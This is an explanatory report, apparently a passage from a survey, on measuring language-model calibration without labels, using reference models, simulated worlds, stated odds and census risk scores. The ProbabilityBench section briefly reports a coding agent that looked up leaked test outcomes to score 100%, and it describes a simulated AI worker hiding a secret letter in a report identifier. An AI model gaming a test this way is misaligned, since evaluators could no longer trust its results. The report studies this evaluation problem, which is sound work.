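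If the evaluator repairs a set of answers by replacing them with the closest coherent set, measured by squared distance, the Brier score over the whole set can't get worse, whatever the labels are. But Kato shows that calibration error can get worse. In Kato's example, a model always gives three mutually exclusive options probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the options are true 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The closest coherent answers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

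| | Answers | Provable error | Actual calibration error | Mean squared error against the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.057 |
| After | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.047 |

The repaired answers pass every consistency check, yet their calibration error is higher than before. Once a developer has used these checks to correct or train a model, passing them is no longer useful evidence that it is calibrated, and the evaluator needs labels again.

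## Reference models and questions with known probabilities

Logic can prove that some answers are miscalibrated, but it can't show how often the statements are true. Evaluators can partly replace labels with a second model whose credences they already trust, or with questions whose probabilities they know. They may know these probabilities because they designed the process that produces the outcomes, or because they have data on a large population.

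### A trusted reference model

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls two models mutually calibrated if a single set of labels could make both calibrated. If no such labels exist, at least one model is miscalibrated, and an evaluator who trusts that one is calibrated can conclude that the other is miscalibrated.

In their example, two models estimate the chance that each of many investments will double in value. The reference model always answers 50%. The model under test answers 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the other half, so its answers average 40%. A calibrated model's average answer equals the base rate, here the share of investments that double, so the two models can't both be calibrated. If the reference model is calibrated, half of the investments double, and the other model's answers are too low by 10 percentage points on average.

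Two models can have the same average probability even when no set of labels would make both calibrated. For example, two models might each answer 0.1 to half of the statements and 0.9 to the rest, with one answering 0.1 exactly where the other answers 0.9. Both average 0.5, but where they answer 0.1 and 0.9 to the same statements, the first is calibrated only if 10% of those statements are true and the second only if 90% are.

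#### Correcting the other model

Kong and colleagues use the contradiction to correct the untrusted model, in four steps:

1. Collect both models' answers to the same unlabelled questions.
2. Consider every set of labels that would make the reference calibrated. For each set, work out the share of true statements at each of the other model's answers.
3. Find the shares that are closest to that model's actual answers.
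4. Replace each answer with the corresponding share.

In the investment example, the reference requires the two shares to average 50%. Of the pairs with that average, 0.2 and 0.8 is the closest to 0.1 and 0.7 by squared distance. From then on, the corrected model outputs 0.8 wherever it would have output 0.7, without using the reference again.

If the reference is calibrated, this correction lowers the expected Brier score whatever the labels are. In the example, the Brier score falls by exactly 0.01. Kong and colleagues also prove that such a guarantee is possible only when the two models aren't mutually calibrated. The guarantee doesn't extend to ECE. If none of the investments rated 10% double and all of those rated 70% do, the ECE is 0.2 before and after the correction.

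The evaluator can also measure closeness in a way that suits the log score. The correction in the investment example then becomes a log-odds shift, which turns 0.1 and 0.7 into 0.18 and 0.82. The choice of measure affects how well the correction removes a base-rate artifact. Suppose the reference always answers 0.2 on the set with 20% true statements. The log-score version turns the two-answer model's 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.059, which are exactly calibrated. The Brier version subtracts 0.192 from both answers and leaves an ECE of 0.069.

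#### When the reference has the wrong base rate

A reference that suits a different base rate can increase the calibration error. If the reference always answers 0.5 on the set with 20% true statements, the method raises the two-answer model's credences until they average 0.5, and the ECE rises from 0.192 to 0.30.

The method also fails if both models have the same base-rate error. Suppose the reference is another model that is as accurate as the two-answer model, makes independent mistakes and is also calibrated on balanced sets. On the set with 20% true statements, both models give an average probability of 0.392, and some set of labels would make both calibrated. The method therefore changes nothing, although each model has an ECE of 0.192. Two versions of the same model could easily share a base-rate error.

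Kong and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee for an imperfect reference, but its conditions are much stricter than necessary. In the investment example, it applies only if between 49.75% and 50.25% of the investments double, whereas the Brier score improves whenever more than 45% do.

#### Experiments on three model families

The experiments used multiple-choice questions and three families of models with about 8 billion parameters. In each family, the base model, trained only to predict text, was the reference for correcting the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model was usually more accurate but also more overconfident. The table gives confidence ECE on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up part of MMLU, and on CommonsenseQA. The last column shows results for temperature scaling, which needs labels.

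| Model and test | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned model, corrected | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
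| Ministral 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

Across these tests and the full MMLU, the correction cut the ECE by 45 to 87%. It worked least well for Llama, where a simpler label-free method that only rescales the log-odds reached 0.045 on MMLU-Redux. Some figures also depend on the measurement method. Qwen's 0.035 becomes 0.069 when the bins hold equal numbers of answers instead of having equal widths, though this is still well below 0.127. Because these are confidence ECEs, similar results on true/false statements could hide a base-rate artifact.

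A control experiment suggests that knowing the base rate does little to reduce overconfidence. Kong and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used a reference that gave every position the same probability. This reference is calibrated, but it contains only how often each position is correct. On MMLU-Redux, it reduced the ECE by only 3 to 10%, so most of the improvement in the main experiment came from the base models' answers to individual questions.

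The evaluator still needs a reason to trust the reference. In eight of the nine combinations of model and test, about 50 to 200 labelled questions were enough to confirm that the base model had a lower ECE than the tuned one, and the ninth took 750. A lower ECE doesn't show that the reference suits the base rate of a new set, so for true/false statements the evaluator should also compare the reference's average credence with the share of true statements in a small labelled sample from that set.

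### Simulated worlds with exact probabilities

If the evaluator knows that the right credence in a statement is 0.7, a model that answers 0.9 is off by 0.2 on that one statement. The evaluator doesn't have to group answers into bins to measure this error, and it doesn't depend on whether the statement happens to turn out true. The evaluator can also choose the base rate.

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three simulated worlds of this kind, about whether scientific papers are accepted, whether an AI system is leaking a secret, and whether companies default on their debts. In each world, a program draws a set of facts at random, applies a fixed rule to get the outcome and writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden possibilities that fit the memo gives the exact probability of the outcome.

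The leak world is simple enough to work out by hand. An AI worker files a report under a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it replaces one letter with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. The memo narrows the secret letter down to a range of, for example, four letters. If the letter at that position is outside the range, the worker can't have planted it. A planted letter is always inside the range, and a random letter is inside it 4/26 of the time, so if the letter is inside, the probability of a leak is 1/(1 + 4/26) = 0.867.

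The evaluator can change the base rate by changing how often the worker leaks the secret. Lowering it from 50% to 20% reduces the correct probability in this case from 0.867 to 0.619, as the log-odds shift predicts. The evaluator can then give a model examples that reflect the new rate and check whether its answers move by the right amount. The benchmark's own base rates are 24.1% for accepted papers, 50% for leaks and 21.1% for defaults.

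The memos don't explain the rules, so Dai and colleagues also gave the models 25 example memos with their outcomes. They scored 16 models by KL divergence, which is how far a model's expected log score exceeds that of the exact probabilities, so zero is perfect. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on leaks and defaults.

More examples didn't always help. On papers, Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Always answering 24.1% would give a divergence of about 0.36, so with 50 examples Luna did worse than a constant answer. Luna's response to examples varied a lot between runs, but the result is still a reason not to assume that labelled examples in the prompt will fix a model's base rate.

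#### Testing the measures themselves

Exact probabilities can also show how well a calibration measure works. Dai and colleagues treated the exact probabilities as a model's answers and scored them against yes/no outcomes. They used about 50 subgroups and looked for the largest calibration gap in any combination of subgroup and credence bin, weighting each gap by the size of the combination. The true gap is zero in every combination, but the estimate was positive at every sample size and shrank only as the sample grew. ECE has the same upward bias, and picking the largest of many gaps makes the bias worse.

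A few labels per statement are a poor substitute for the exact probabilities. If every case has a probability of 0.5 and gets two independent labels, about half of the cases will seem certain because their two labels agree.

Exact probabilities can also expose leaked answers. When Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent access to the test outcomes in the default world, one of its programs looked them up and got 100% right. Its expected accuracy under the exact probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the visible information allows.

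### Odds stated in the prompt

A simpler way to establish the right probability is to ask questions that contain enough information to calculate it. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on sentences about random events and recorded the probabilities they gave to the possible next words. In one example, someone draws a marble from a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, although the right answer is about 50%.

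Without an instruction to match the numbers, naming the likelier colour would be a reasonable way to finish the sentence. The prompts for the instruction-tuned models included that instruction, but every model still did worse than a fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous colour. The rule was off by about 0.11 on average, and the best model, GPT-3.5, by about 0.21.

Irrelevant details often affected the answers more than the numbers did. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini nearly always chose purple, whichever colour had more marbles, but when white came first, it chose the more numerous colour. An evaluator who uses stated odds therefore has to vary the order of the options and the wording to control for response bias.

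Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from the company behind the study, reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were not obviously better. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first one listed. The GPT-5 models answered with reasoning switched off, because their token probabilities are available only in that mode. These results are therefore weak evidence of the percentages the same models would state after reasoning, when they could divide 99 by 197.

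### Risk scores for real populations

Population surveys provide questions whose answers are uncertain even to a well-informed forecaster. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on data from a large US census survey. The main question was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given ten details such as age and place of birth. People with the same details have different incomes, so a good model should often give a middling probability. The prompt described the people as US residents in 2018 to specify which population the probabilities should match.

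A survey doesn't supply exact probabilities as a simulated world does, but Cruz and colleagues compared the credences with the incomes of 160,000 people, so sampling noise is very small. An evaluator can also vary the base rate by moving the income threshold. This changes the question, so the log-odds shift may not apply, but a well-informed model could work out the new rate without being told it.

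The base models' token probabilities clustered around 0.5, while those of the tuned models were often close to 0 or 1. The tuned models gave much more extreme answers than the base models even when the prompt included only a person's place of birth and race. Asking the tuned models for a number usually improved their scores. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.16. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so always answering 0.37 would give a Brier score of 0.23. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities scored slightly worse than that, although they ranked people well.

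The tuned Gemma 7B is an extreme case. Its ECE was 0.61 because it confidently put everyone in the higher income group, but its AUROC was 0.84, almost the same as GPT-4o mini's 0.85. Its scores still separated higher earners from lower earners well, and most of its calibration error came from a strong bias towards one answer.

These models are now old, and the default world in ProbabilityBench is a more recent test of a similar skill. With 25 examples, models ranked differently there than on papers, so doing well on one kind of risk doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Likewise, Cruz and colleagues found at least one well-calibrated model for each of their five survey questions, but it wasn't always the same model.

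### Does the skill carry over to facts?

These tests require different abilities. Marble questions test whether a model can turn stated numbers into a probability. Simulated worlds test whether it can infer a rule from examples. Factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, test whether it can judge how reliable its own knowledge is. A model could calculate odds perfectly and still give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a credence of 0.95.

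Instruction tuning made token probabilities more extreme on questions about marbles and incomes. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, the tuned models also had a higher ECE than the base models on every test of knowledge. This is some evidence that if a tuned model's token probabilities are overconfident on questions about marbles, they are probably overconfident on questions about facts too.

Good calibration seems to carry over less reliably. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of only 0.021 on MMLU-Redux before tuning, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, had one of 0.25 on incomes. The comparison is rough because the models and the types of ECE differ, but the gap is large. Results can differ even between two sets of factual questions. Lovering and colleagues cite one study that found OpenAI's GPT models well calibrated on such questions and another that found the opposite.

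A direct test would give the same models questions with known odds, such as "Is it true that the marble is red?", and factual questions, such as "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" Both sets would use the same wording and the same way of reading the credences. The evaluator would then fit a calibration slope for each model on each set and check whether models with a good slope on the known odds also have one on the facts. The slope is a better choice than ECE here because the two sets may have different base rates.
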